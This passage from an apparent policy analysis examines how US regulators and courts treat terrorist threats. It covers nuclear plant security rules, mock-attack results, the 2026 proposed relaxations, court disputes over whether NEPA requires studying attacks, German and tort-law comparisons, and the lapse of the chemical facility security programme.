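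By then the Energy Policy Act of 2005 had required the NRC to revise the threat by regulation and to consider 12 factors, including the events of September 11, suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, help from several employees, large explosives, fires, and threats from water and air. The 2007 regulation turned requirements similar to those in the 2003 orders into general rules. It included several of the factors and added waterborne bombs and cyber attacks. The agency left out attacks from the air, which it could do because the law required it only to consider each factor.

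### Why the threat excludes air attack

The NRC received 919 comments on its draft of the 2007 rule, and about 820 supported shielding plants from aircraft with a "beamhenge" or a similar barrier. A beamhenge is a screen of steel beams and cables set some distance from the reactor buildings. The NRC replied that actively stopping an aircraft takes military weapons, such as ground-based missiles. A company would need time to identify a hostile plane and get permission to fire, and its missiles might harm people nearby. The agency left stopping aircraft to the armed forces and aviation authorities, and required plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

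These are good reasons not to give missiles to power companies, but they don't apply to steel screens, which don't require anyone to authorize firing at an aircraft. The NRC rejected the screens because it considered the plants' preparations sufficient. It cited engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found that an aircraft was unlikely both to damage the core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health. It also said that workers would have time to respond if a release occurred. In 2006 it nevertheless ordered further measures against the loss of large areas of a plant to fire or explosion.

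The NRC did not call air attack too improbable or speculative, and attackers had in fact discussed it. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which has long pressed for tighter nuclear security, describes the evidence in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). According to the government's 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda operatives considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they mistakenly thought its airspace was protected. These attackers adapted their plans to the defences they expected, which suggests that visible defences can protect a plant even when nobody tests them.

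Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and a local group from California challenged the exclusion in court, and New York State joined the case. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a federal appeals court ruled for the agency. It held that the NRC had considered air attack, as Congress required, and had adequately explained its choice. The judges reviewed the agency's reasoning and did not decide for themselves how well a plant would survive a crash. Other courts have disagreed about whether agencies must study attacks in environmental reviews, a separate question that a later section covers.

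In 2009 the NRC chose a middle course for new reactors. Its aircraft-impact rule, 10 CFR 50.150, requires designers to assess the effects of a large airliner hitting their reactor. They must show that, with little action by operators, the core would stay cooled or the containment, the strong building around the reactor, would stay intact. The rule also covers spent fuel. Thickening a wall or separating two pumps costs much less at the design stage than in a finished plant, and neither requires the company to fight attackers.

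That rule will expire on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, under the agency's *The Sunset Rule* (2026). The NRC set the date to carry out Executive Order 14270, in which President Donald Trump told agencies to put expiry dates on energy regulations. It argued that the expiring rule goes beyond the adequate protection that the law requires and partly overlaps with other rules. It also said that better airport security and stronger cockpit doors had made such an attack "significantly less likely". The NRC was therefore claiming that the attack is improbable, but it did not estimate the probability.

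The agency's argument about cost is incomplete. In 2009 it estimated the rule's costs but not its benefits, apart from describing an "improvement in knowledge" about how new reactors would cope. Most of the cost was for the analysis, since large reactors already had strong containments. Some newer designs may lack them, so the NRC expects that protecting these reactors would cost far more than it assumed in 2009, and more than the safety benefit would justify. But a reactor with less built-in protection may also gain more from adding some. The NRC acknowledges the weaker protection and says that smaller plants with safer designs at least partly make up for it. It has promised a full analysis of costs and benefits before it removes the rule, though it has already said it expects the costs to outweigh the benefits for these newer designs.

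### What mock attacks have found

The NRC uses force-on-force exercises to test whether a plant's guards can defeat the attackers described in the written threat. A mock attack team tries to reach a target set and simulate its destruction while the guards try to stop it. The NRC has run such exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

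By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of those tested (47%), the guards could not stop the mock attackers from destroying enough equipment to melt the core. Lyman notes that the companies knew about the tests beforehand and had strengthened their security, so a surprise attack by an equally capable team might have succeeded more often. The failure rate is unusually direct evidence of the plants' vulnerability, but it does not show how likely a real attack was.

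The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998 after pressure from the industry, which Lyman says the results had embarrassed. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, and other staff supported him. The NRC restored the programme after the dispute reached the press. It was preparing to let companies run their own exercises under its observation when the September 11 attacks made that politically difficult. In 2005 Congress required force-on-force exercises at least once every three years, up from about once every eight.

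Since then about 5% to 10% of plants have failed each year, according to Lyman. Because the NRC had also made the attacker stronger, the large fall from 47% probably reflects a real improvement, though the two figures are not perfectly comparable because the NRC changed the exercises too. The later rate is also based on few tests. The United States has fewer than 60 operating nuclear sites, so if the NRC tests a third of them each year, a rate of 5% to 10% means one or two failures. With numbers this small, a real decline in security could take several years to show up.

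### "Credible risks" and the changes of 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to revise its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The word "credible" is ambiguous, since it could exclude attacks that somebody thinks improbable, attacks that nobody has shown to be feasible, or only attacks that are impossible. The NRC has since changed how it tests plants and proposed changing what it requires of them.

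On 3 April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led force-on-force exercises by 2028. After that, operators will conduct the exercises, and the NRC will watch one at each inspection. NRC staff had recommended keeping two exercises and letting operators take a larger part in planning them. The commissioners also agreed to stop labeling the results "effective" or "ineffective". Routine security inspections will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

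Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that operators know their plants best and would make the exercises more realistic, and that without a pass or fail, both sides would concentrate on learning. The NRC will still choose the target. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the agency will also keep the power to review and approve the scenarios, and that inspectors will focus on the activities that matter most for security.

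Lyman objects that the commissioners chose an option their staff had not offered, and doubts that it is legal under the 2005 law. The plan resembles the one the industry proposed before September 11, which Orrik called a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping" of whatever the industry decided it could afford. Groom is right that an operator's knowledge can make an attack more realistic, but only if the mock attackers get to use it, and an operator has little reason to help them win. Dropping the labels will also make it harder to find out whether the new arrangement has made plants less secure. Because earlier tests had clear results, the public learned in 1998 that 27 of 57 plants had failed.

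In June 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader security rule. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement (NRC, 2026) that the agency's regulations had "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". The proposal would replace many detailed instructions with general standards that operators could meet in their own ways. The NRC projects in the published proposal (NRC, 2026) that the changes would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. That is roughly $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. The total includes savings from changes to drug testing and other matters, so it does not show how much companies would save on guards.

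The main changes for power reactors are these:

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| What security must prevent | Significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel | A radioactive release above set dose limits |
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the operator's plan needs |
| Help from police | Supports the plant's own force | May replace it, if the Commission approves first |
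| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Every year | Every three years |

Operators would still have to protect against the design basis threat and run at least one full mock attack a year. The most important change is the first in the table. Today the guards must keep attackers from seriously damaging the core, even if the containment would keep the radioactivity in. Under the proposal, an operator could count on the containment and other safety features, so a meltdown caused by attackers would not violate the standard if the dose outside stayed under the limit.

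That limit is a radiation dose of 25 rem over two hours for a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area, with a similar limit farther out for the whole release. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 melted about half of a reactor's core, but the NRC estimated that the highest dose to anyone off the site was below 0.1 rem. The limit allows about 250 times that dose, so Lyman has a sound basis for saying, in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack with worse results than Three Mile Island. The NRC wrote the limit for judging reactor designs against hypothetical accidents, and according to a footnote in the regulations, it does not represent an acceptable emergency dose to the public.

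Lyman has also written that the agency would not consider a meltdown like Three Mile Island's to be radiological sabotage. This is not quite accurate, because the proposal does not list the definition of radiological sabotage among those it would change. The existing definition covers any deliberate act against a plant or shipment that could directly or indirectly endanger public health and safety through radiation. The proposal would change the result that security must prevent, and his criticism of that change is still valid.

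The NRC has good reason to move away from core damage as a standard, because some new reactors have no conventional core to damage. A dose limit works for any design, and it rewards companies for building reactors that can't release much radioactivity whatever an attacker does. If a company showed that no attack within the design basis threat could cause a dose above the limit, even without guards or operator action, it would be exempt from most of the physical security rule. Security by design of this kind is more dependable than a guard's reactions.

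The reason is weaker for existing plants, which do have conventional cores. The NRC says they already meet the new standard by preventing core damage, and none would have to change. But they could choose to switch. The NRC also asked the public whether the new standard would help future plants at all, since another rule already gives them a flexible standard. If it wouldn't, the main effect would be to let existing plants reduce their protection.

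Lyman argues that local police have other duties, might arrive late, and lack the training and equipment to fight modern terrorists. His statement omits the required Commission approval, which would give the NRC a chance to check these points at each site. He also cites drones and AI-assisted cyber attacks as reasons to think the threat is growing. He does, however, welcome the one requirement that the proposal makes stricter. Companies would have to guard certain more highly enriched fuels better against theft, because terrorists might use them in a nuclear weapon.

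Much of the NRC's case for fewer drills rests on the good record of existing guard forces. New operators have no such record, and the agency asked whether the relaxed rules should apply to them too. Existing forces also earned their record during years of frequent drills and NRC-run tests, so it is weaker evidence of how guards would perform with fewer of both.

The security rule is not yet final. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed its publication date as 23 November 2026. By September the date had moved to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, plants must keep at least ten armed responders and prevent attackers from seriously damaging the core.

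## When do courts accept that an attack is too remote to consider?

The design basis threat defines which attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed on whether the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) also requires the NRC to study what would happen if an attack succeeded. They disagreed less about how likely an attack is than about how closely a licence must be connected to an attack before the agency granting the licence has to consider the attack.

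### What NEPA requires

NEPA makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions, such as licensing a reactor, before taking them. If the effects may be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, a detailed report that also compares alternatives. It can begin with a shorter environmental assessment and stop there if it finds no significant impact.

NEPA governs how agencies decide but leaves the decision to them. It would not stop the NRC from licensing a fuel store even if a study found that an attack on the store would be disastrous. An agency that loses a NEPA case therefore has to spend time on a study, but it doesn't have to hire guards or thicken walls. The public gets information and a chance to challenge it.

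An agency has to study only effects that are reasonably foreseeable, and courts excuse it from studying "remote and speculative" ones. Neither phrase has a defined probability, so judges have had to decide which one describes an attack.

### The NRC's four reasons

In 2001 Private Fuel Storage was seeking a licence to keep spent reactor fuel on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in Utah. After September 11 the state asked the NRC to study what would happen if terrorists flew a loaded jumbo jet into the site. The commissioners refused in December 2002. Their decision, *In the Matter of Private Fuel Storage L.L.C* (2002), also known as CLI-02-25, rests on four main reasons.

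The commissioners called an attack speculative and too far removed from the expected consequences of granting a licence. They argued that earthquake risk depends on a facility's site, whereas terrorism is a global problem that exists independently of the facility, so the licence had only a weak causal link to any attack. They also argued that if NEPA required a study of terrorism here, agencies would have to study it for thousands of highways, dams and bridges.

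The commissioners also said that nobody could determine the probability of an attack on a particular site. Utah proposed assuming an attack and analyzing only its consequences. The commissioners rejected this as a "worst case" analysis, which NEPA does not require under a 1989 Supreme Court ruling. Their last reason was that a useful NEPA review, being public, would show terrorists where a site was weak and how its owners protected it. The NRC was already reviewing its security rules and saw nothing to gain from a second review under NEPA.

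Secrecy is the strongest of the four reasons, because the law forbids the NRC from publishing some of the details. The argument about probability is weaker. The commissioners said that no method could determine the likelihood of an attack, yet they guessed that the chance of a catastrophic crash was "minuscule", partly because the site was in a remote desert and its casks were strong. But a strong cask mainly affects how much harm an attack would do, which is what Utah wanted the NRC to study.

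### The Ninth Circuit's answers

Pacific Gas and Electric wanted a similar store, with room for 140 casks, at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant on the California coast. It expected to run out of space for spent fuel in 2006 and would then have had to shut the reactors without the new store. The NRC approved the store and, relying on its 2002 decision, left terrorism out of the environmental review. The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, challenged the approval with the Sierra Club and a resident. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found all four of the NRC's reasons for excluding terrorism unreasonable.

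The NRC's causal argument relied on *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision. After the accident at Three Mile Island, residents objected to restarting the plant's other reactor, saying that fear of another accident would damage their mental health. The Court held that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. It compared this to proximate cause, the rule in injury law that limits liability to harm closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct. Restarting the reactor would create a risk, residents would perceive the risk, and the perception would harm them. The Court found that chain too long. In a footnote, however, it said that effects that would occur if the risk came true, as in an actual accident, were "an entirely different case".

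The Ninth Circuit relied on that footnote and described a chain of three events: a federal action, a change in the physical environment, and an effect on people. *Metropolitan Edison* concerned the link between the second and third events, while the Diablo Canyon case concerned the link between the first and second, that is, between the licence and an attack. The court tested that link by asking only whether an attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that the NRC could ignore it. It had used the same test in 1988, when it excused the Air Force from studying nuclear war before building a network of emergency radio towers.

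The court held that an attack on Diablo Canyon was not too remote to consider. The NRC had declared all such attacks too remote as a matter of law, without answering the group's claims that the store would be a prime target and would make an attack on the site more likely. The judges also found the NRC's position inconsistent with its ongoing "top to bottom" security review and its requirement, in place since 1977, that plants prepare for a design basis threat.

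The NRC was inconsistent, but that proves less than the court suggested. An agency can sensibly guard against something it thinks improbable, so the NRC's precautions don't show that an attack was likely. But taking those precautions required the NRC to describe possible attacks well enough to plan for them, which undermines its claim that it had no useful way to assess them.

The court said the NRC didn't need to put a number on the probability of an attack to study how someone might carry it out, where the site was vulnerable and what might be released. In 1983 the agency itself had recommended using expert judgement and assumed scenarios when data on events such as sabotage were limited. This is the court's best argument, because engineers can study the consequences of an attack without knowing its likelihood. The court was less convincing when it questioned whether the risk was impossible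 to quantify. It cited the government's public terrorism alerts and a commercial index of terrorism risk, but neither could have given the NRC the probability of an attack on one fuel store in California.

The judges agreed that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis but said that the group had not asked for one. The group wanted the NRC to study the range of effects an attack might have, and an attack is not a worst case just because it is improbable.

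On secrecy, the Ninth Circuit cited a 1981 case about storing nuclear weapons in Hawaii, in which the Supreme Court said that an agency might have to consider environmental effects even if it could not publish its analysis. The NRC could do the same, and it could also hear from residents without telling them what it knew. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back without telling the agency what to conclude.

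### Why the Third Circuit disagreed

Three years later, in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, sided with the NRC. The owner of the Oyster Creek plant wanted to renew its licence, which was about to expire, for another 20 years, and the state wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack first. The judges held that the test from *Metropolitan Edison* did apply, so the state had to show a reasonably close causal relationship between renewing the licence and the harm from an attack.

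The judges also used a 2004 Supreme Court case about Mexican trucks to decide what counted as close. In that case, the Transportation Department wrote safety rules for the trucks but had no power to keep them out of the country, so it didn't have to study the effects of the extra traffic. The Ninth Circuit had cited the case for NEPA's general requirements and purposes but had not applied it to causation. The Third Circuit did, and concluded that an agency's responsibility under NEPA ends roughly where its control ends. The NRC controls the equipment inside a plant, but other agencies control the airspace above it. For the renewed licence to lead to a release of radioactivity, a terrorist would have to commit a crime and the agencies charged with preventing it would have to fail.

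The judges found support in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. Under its rules, a third person's crime usually breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have realised they were creating an opportunity for it. Such an opportunity could be a temptation to which "a recognizable percentage of humanity" would yield, or a place where unusually vicious people are likely to be. New Jersey had shown neither. The court also called an air attack on a nuclear plant "extraordinary", because there had never been one.

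Lack of precedent is weak evidence that an attack is remote, because before 11 September 2001 no one had deliberately flown an airliner into an office tower either. The argument about control is stronger, but it applies much better to aircraft than to attackers on foot, whom the NRC requires plants to stop. Even with aircraft, the NRC can influence how much damage a crash would do. Later in 2009 it issued its aircraft-impact rule, which required designers of new reactors to assess that damage.

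The comparison with injury law also has limits. Courts use proximate cause to decide who should pay for harm, and it may well be unfair to make a careless company pay for a terrorist's crime. But NEPA is meant to inform a decision, and the effects of an attack can be worth knowing whoever is to blame. On the other hand, the footnote in *Metropolitan Edison* gave an accident as its example, so it doesn't show how the Supreme Court would treat a crime. The Third Circuit also had a practical reason to limit what agencies must study, since studying every possible crime would take staff away from other work.

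The court's second, independent reason for its ruling was that the NRC had already studied the matter. In a 1996 general report on licence renewals, the NRC said that nobody could accurately quantify the threat of sabotage, but that the risk was small and the damage should be no worse than in a severe accident. New Jersey had offered no evidence that an air attack would be different, or that the NRC could analyse one more usefully. The court accepted that an agency can't escape NEPA merely by calling a risk unquantifiable, but it put the burden on challengers to show that a better analysis is possible, which is hard to do when the agency keeps the relevant information secret.

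The two rulings created a split between the circuits, as Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted. The Third Circuit observed that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility and Oyster Creek an existing one, but said its main disagreement with the Ninth Circuit was over the legal test. The NRC continued to maintain that outside the Ninth Circuit, NEPA did not require it to study terrorism, so whether it studied the risk at a particular plant depended partly on the plant's location.

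### What the NRC's Diablo Canyon study found

In May 2007, less than a year after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the NRC published a draft of the study the court had required. It published the final version that August. NRC staff used information from police and intelligence agencies to choose "plausible" attacks, including ground assaults and the crash of a large aircraft. They took earlier generic calculations of the radiation that attacks on fuel stores might release, and checked whether the assumptions about casks, fuel and weather suited Diablo Canyon.

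The staff estimated that even the most severe of these attacks would give the nearest resident a dose of less than 5 rem, and probably much less. US rules allow a nuclear worker 5 rem a year. The NRC concluded that the store would have no significant effect on the environment and that it did not need to write a full impact statement. It still gave no number for the probability of an attack, which it described as very low and "qualitatively assessed to be acceptable".

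The study shows that the NRC could analyse the consequences of an attack without estimating its probability, as the Ninth Circuit had said. The reliability of the result is harder to judge, because the NRC kept secret the attack scenarios and the amounts of radioactive material released in them. The Mothers for Peace proposed a scenario in which an attacker sets fire to the fuel in a canister and contaminates a wide area. The published doses were so low that the group inferred the NRC had left this scenario out.

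The group asked for a closed hearing at which it could see the secret material, and the NRC refused. The same three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). They held that neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing, even if the group's lawyer and expert had security clearances. The judges doubted the NRC's claim that hearings on other attack scenarios would be impracticable, but accepted that such hearings would reveal too much. They were also satisfied that the staff had known about the fire scenario and had told the commissioners that it did not change the conclusion.

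After nine years of proceedings, the group had established that the NRC must study attacks at Diablo Canyon, but it could not test the most important assumptions. Such a study may still improve the agency's own decision, but it does less to inform the public, which is NEPA's other aim.

### The Energy Department's approach

The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and the nuclear weapons sites, chose to apply the Ninth Circuit's approach beyond the western states and beyond nuclear projects. In October 2006 the court ruled against the department over a planned laboratory for dangerous pathogens at Livermore, California, because the department's environmental assessment left out terrorism. On 1 December the department's NEPA office sent its staff a memorandum on the need to consider "intentional destructive acts" in environmental documents.

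The department's later reports on ordinary power lines, for example, include short sections on sabotage. This is some evidence against the NRC's warning that a duty to study terrorism would have no stopping point. The studies may still have been of little use, since a few paragraphs could satisfy the duty without giving readers much information.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed NEPA in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, particularly projects they do not regulate, such as new oil wells along the line. It also told lower courts to defer to agencies' judgements about how much to study. On 21 July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington applied that deference to the NRC, according to the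 National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The court let the agency decide not to spend more on studying how climate change might contribute to severe accidents.

*Seven County* does not plainly settle the dispute over terrorism. An oil well is a separate project, whereas radioactivity released in an attack on a fuel store would come from the project the NRC had licensed. But the courts' deference would make it easier for the NRC to defend a brief study, or perhaps a well-explained refusal to make one. In 2006, the Ninth Circuit examined the NRC's reasons much more closely than courts may now be willing to.

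The White House Council on Environmental Quality repealed the government-wide NEPA rules, effective 11 April 2025. A 1986 version of those rules, which the Ninth Circuit cited, required agencies to cover catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The NRC did not consider itself bound by rules it had not adopted, though it gave them substantial deference. Agencies now write their own procedures, and the Department of Energy substantially revised its own in 2025.

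The NRC's own proposal, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, published on 7 July 2026, would limit environmental reviews to effects that the agency has legal power to address. Reviews could no longer consider the dust and noise of building most plants, for instance. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), the new definition of "effects" would also exclude those that are remote in time or place, result from a long causal chain, or are beyond the agency's ability to prevent.

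The NRC doesn't mention terrorism in its explanation of the new definition, and the definition could support either side. It could be read to keep attacks within the scope of a review, because an attack on a plant involves both radiation hazards and what the Atomic Energy Act calls the common defense and security, and the NRC has power over both. It can require stronger casks or more guards, or refuse a licence. But the NRC could also argue, as the Third Circuit did, that a terrorist's crime makes the causal chain too long and that the agency has no power to stop aircraft.

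The proposal would also add licence renewals and construction permits to the NRC's categorical exclusions, the list of actions that normally need no environmental study. This change may be more important than the definition of "effects", which will rarely matter if a renewal needs no study at all. A separate rule, in force since 29 April 2026, already excludes some approvals of changes to physical security and cybersecurity, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026).

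The attorneys general of 14 states, joined by Harris County, Texas, asked the NRC to withdraw the July proposal. They argued that NEPA requires the agency to study all reasonably foreseeable effects of a licence (Attorneys General, 2026). The comment period closed on 21 August, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

### Residual risk in Germany

German courts faced a similar dispute under the country's Atomic Energy Act, which allows a licence for a fuel store only if the operator ensures the necessary protection against interference by third parties, including sabotage and terrorism. An operator can therefore lose its licence if an attack is not properly considered, whereas under NEPA the same failure usually leads to another study.

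German law also recognises a "residual risk" that everyone must accept, which is the uncertainty that remains once the required precautions make harm practically impossible. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state need not exclude every conceivable danger from nuclear power. If a terrorist attack counts as residual risk, a plant's neighbours cannot challenge a licence because of it.

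A neighbour of the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant challenged the licence for its fuel store. A regional court dismissed the case, but Germany's Federal Administrative Court overturned that decision in April 2008. It held that deliberate attacks, such as crashing an airliner into the store, could not automatically be classed as residual risk. It also held that the duty to protect against attackers is partly for the benefit of people living nearby, so they can ask a court whether the protection is sufficient.

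The regional court then re-examined the licence and annulled it in June 2013. It found that the federal licensing authority had not adequately investigated and assessed some attacks, including the crash of an Airbus A380. It did not find that the store was unsafe. The annulment became final in 2015, but the fuel stayed in the store under a state government order because there was nowhere else to put it.

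The German courts did not require anyone to show that an attack was likely. They let the authority judge which attacks a store must withstand, but required it to investigate properly before deciding that the protection was good enough. Secrecy caused difficulties too, because the authority withheld documents that might have shown its assessment was sound.

### When a company must foresee someone else's crime

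Courts also decide whether an attack was foreseeable when victims sue a company whose product or carelessness gave the attacker an opportunity. The attack has already happened, so courts ask whether the company should have expected something like it. The word "foreseeable" has since entered American AI laws, which a later section covers.

Two federal appeals courts have held that fertiliser manufacturers were not responsible for terrorist bombings that used fertiliser. *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) concerned the Oklahoma City bombing, and *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) concerned the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. In the second case, the Third Circuit held that the attack was not a natural or probable consequence of any defect in the fertiliser, and that the terrorists' acts broke the chain of causation. It cited both cases in its Oyster Creek ruling ten years later.

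By contrast, in 2003 Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss claims arising from the September 11 attacks. Families of people killed or injured on the ground had sued the airlines, the airport security companies and Boeing, among others. The defendants argued that nobody could have foreseen hijackers deliberately flying airliners into buildings. Hellerstein answered that a crash that kills people on the ground is a foreseeable result of letting hijackers take control of an aircraft, even if the hijackers' exact plan was new.

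All three rulings came before trial and dealt with the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them, so Hellerstein did not find that anyone had been negligent, and the stage of the proceedings doesn't explain the different results. The results differed partly because some courts described the event more broadly than others. In 2001 probably no one expected hijackers to destroy skyscrapers with airliners, but it was foreseeable that a hijacked airliner might crash and kill people below. This can't be the whole explanation, since a court could also have described the fertiliser bombings broadly, as the use of a potentially explosive product in an explosion.

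The larger difference is in what the defendants were supposed to do. Airport screening exists to keep hijackers off aircraft, and careless screening makes a hijacking more likely, so it would make little sense to excuse a screener because a hijacker got through. A fertiliser manufacturer sells a useful product to farmers and usually has no contact with the person who later turns it into a bomb. Boeing was also a manufacturer, but the claim against it concerned cockpit doors, which the plaintiffs said should have kept intruders out.

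This distinction weakens the Third Circuit's use of the fertiliser cases in the Oyster Creek case. The NRC has a legal duty to make plants protect themselves against attackers, so for a ground assault it is more like an airport screener than a fertiliser manufacturer. The comparison is less clear for an air attack, because other agencies were responsible for stopping hijackers and the NRC could only reduce the damage.

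## How do chemical and biological rules guard against theft and misuse?

Two courts declined to hold fertiliser manufacturers responsible for bombings, but governments can still make companies protect dangerous materials before anyone steals them. Most such rules list chemicals, germs or radioactive materials and apply to anyone who holds enough of one. To write the list, a regulator needs to know how much harm a material could do, but not how likely an attack is. However, an attacker may use something that isn't on the list.

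### Security at high-risk chemical plants

In 2006 Congress required DHS to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, and the department set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) the next year. Senator Gary Peters (2023) told the Senate that the programme was a response to the September 11 attacks and the Oklahoma City bombing, meant to stop terrorists from stealing common chemicals or turning them into weapons.

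DHS listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest". Any site holding more than a set amount of one had to report it in an online survey, according to HS Today's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. The department considered the dangers of a release at the site, theft for use elsewhere, and sabotage. It then put the high-risk sites into four tiers, with the strictest requirements for tier 1. By 2023 it had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, based mainly on the quantity and concentration of the chemicals they held, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026).

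High-risk sites had to meet 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, access, computer security and background checks. Each operator wrote its own plan for meeting them, and DHS could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular measure. Inspectors from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections. The problems they found included missing background checks and alarm systems that nobody monitored.

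The rules did not cover every site that held dangerous chemicals. Congress exempted public water systems and sewage works, although many of them use chlorine, which is as dangerous there as in a factory. The programme also depended on companies to report the chemicals they held. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. The depot held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but its owner had never told DHS.

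The rules also required operators to have workers and unescorted visitors checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. CISA checked about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. It spent about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting the companies' costs. That is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but being on the list doesn't show that. The count of 13 also leaves out anyone who didn't apply for a job because of the check.

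### Why the chemical rules lapsed

CFATS had an expiry date, which Congress had extended four times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. With the Senate about to leave for the summer, Senator Peters asked to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported, and the programme expired at the end of the month.

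Paul predicted that "nobody will notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, but trade associations and companies told GAO that losing the watchlist checks was their biggest security problem since the lapse. Companies seldom ask for regulation that costs them money, so their view carries some weight, although the checks were also a service they couldn't buy elsewhere. Four months after the lapse, CISA estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals and that 36,000 workers had not been checked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*.

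The effect on the country's safety is harder to judge. CISA told the GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of ending the programme, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors can readily use. Several years without an attack would prove little, because such attacks were already very rare while the rules were in force.

Attempts to revive the programme have failed so far. In the *Garbarino Amendment*, Representative Andrew Garbarino, who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, proposed setting aside $70 million to run it. In its 2026 report for that committee, the GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have workers checked voluntarily. DHS refused in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. The programme was still lapsed more than three years after Paul's objection, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant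 Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

CISA still offers free advice through a voluntary scheme called ChemLock, but it has cut most on-site assessments. The number of its staff actively working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025. Owners of high-risk sites now decide how much security their sites need.

### An accident rule that leaves out attackers

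The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a separate Risk Management Program to prevent chemical accidents. It covered about 12,500 sites in 2019, including many of the waterworks that CFATS left out, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019). Each site's operator must work out how far the site's worst release could spread, review past accidents, and plan with local emergency services. Sites that could harm people nearby face stricter requirements.

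The programme rests on a section of the Clean Air Act about *accidental* releases. This limit became important after the explosion in West, Texas. Federal investigators announced in 2016 that the fire was arson, and in January 2017 the EPA tightened its rules, partly because of the explosion. Under President Trump, the EPA gave the arson finding as one reason to reconsider the 2017 rule, and repealed much of the rule in 2019. EPA's *RMP Reconsideration Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2019) points out that none of the agency's requirements prevent arson, and that no version of the programme had covered ammonium nitrate anyway.

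The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, disputed the arson finding. It told the EPA that investigators had found no evidence of a deliberate crime, according to Facilities Management Advisor. But the EPA's argument is weak even if someone set the fire. The depot kept its ammonium nitrate in wooden bins in a wooden building near homes, schools and a nursing home. Fireproof bins, a smaller stock or a more remote site would have saved lives however the fire started. The cause matters much more for measures that prevent fires, such as better wiring. The point about ammonium nitrate is stronger, because a rule can't protect people from a chemical it doesn't cover.

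The EPA does take account of attackers in one way, by citing them as a reason to publish less. Its 2017 rule let any member of the public ask a plant about its chemicals. Another agency had warned during drafting that this "could assist terrorists in selecting targets", and the EPA repealed the provision in 2019. In 2024, under President Joe Biden, it restored a right to ask, but only for people who live, work or spend a lot of time within six miles of a plant. It cited studies which found that such information had not contributed to deliberate crimes, and that the industries now under the programme had not had an intentional incident since the 1970s.

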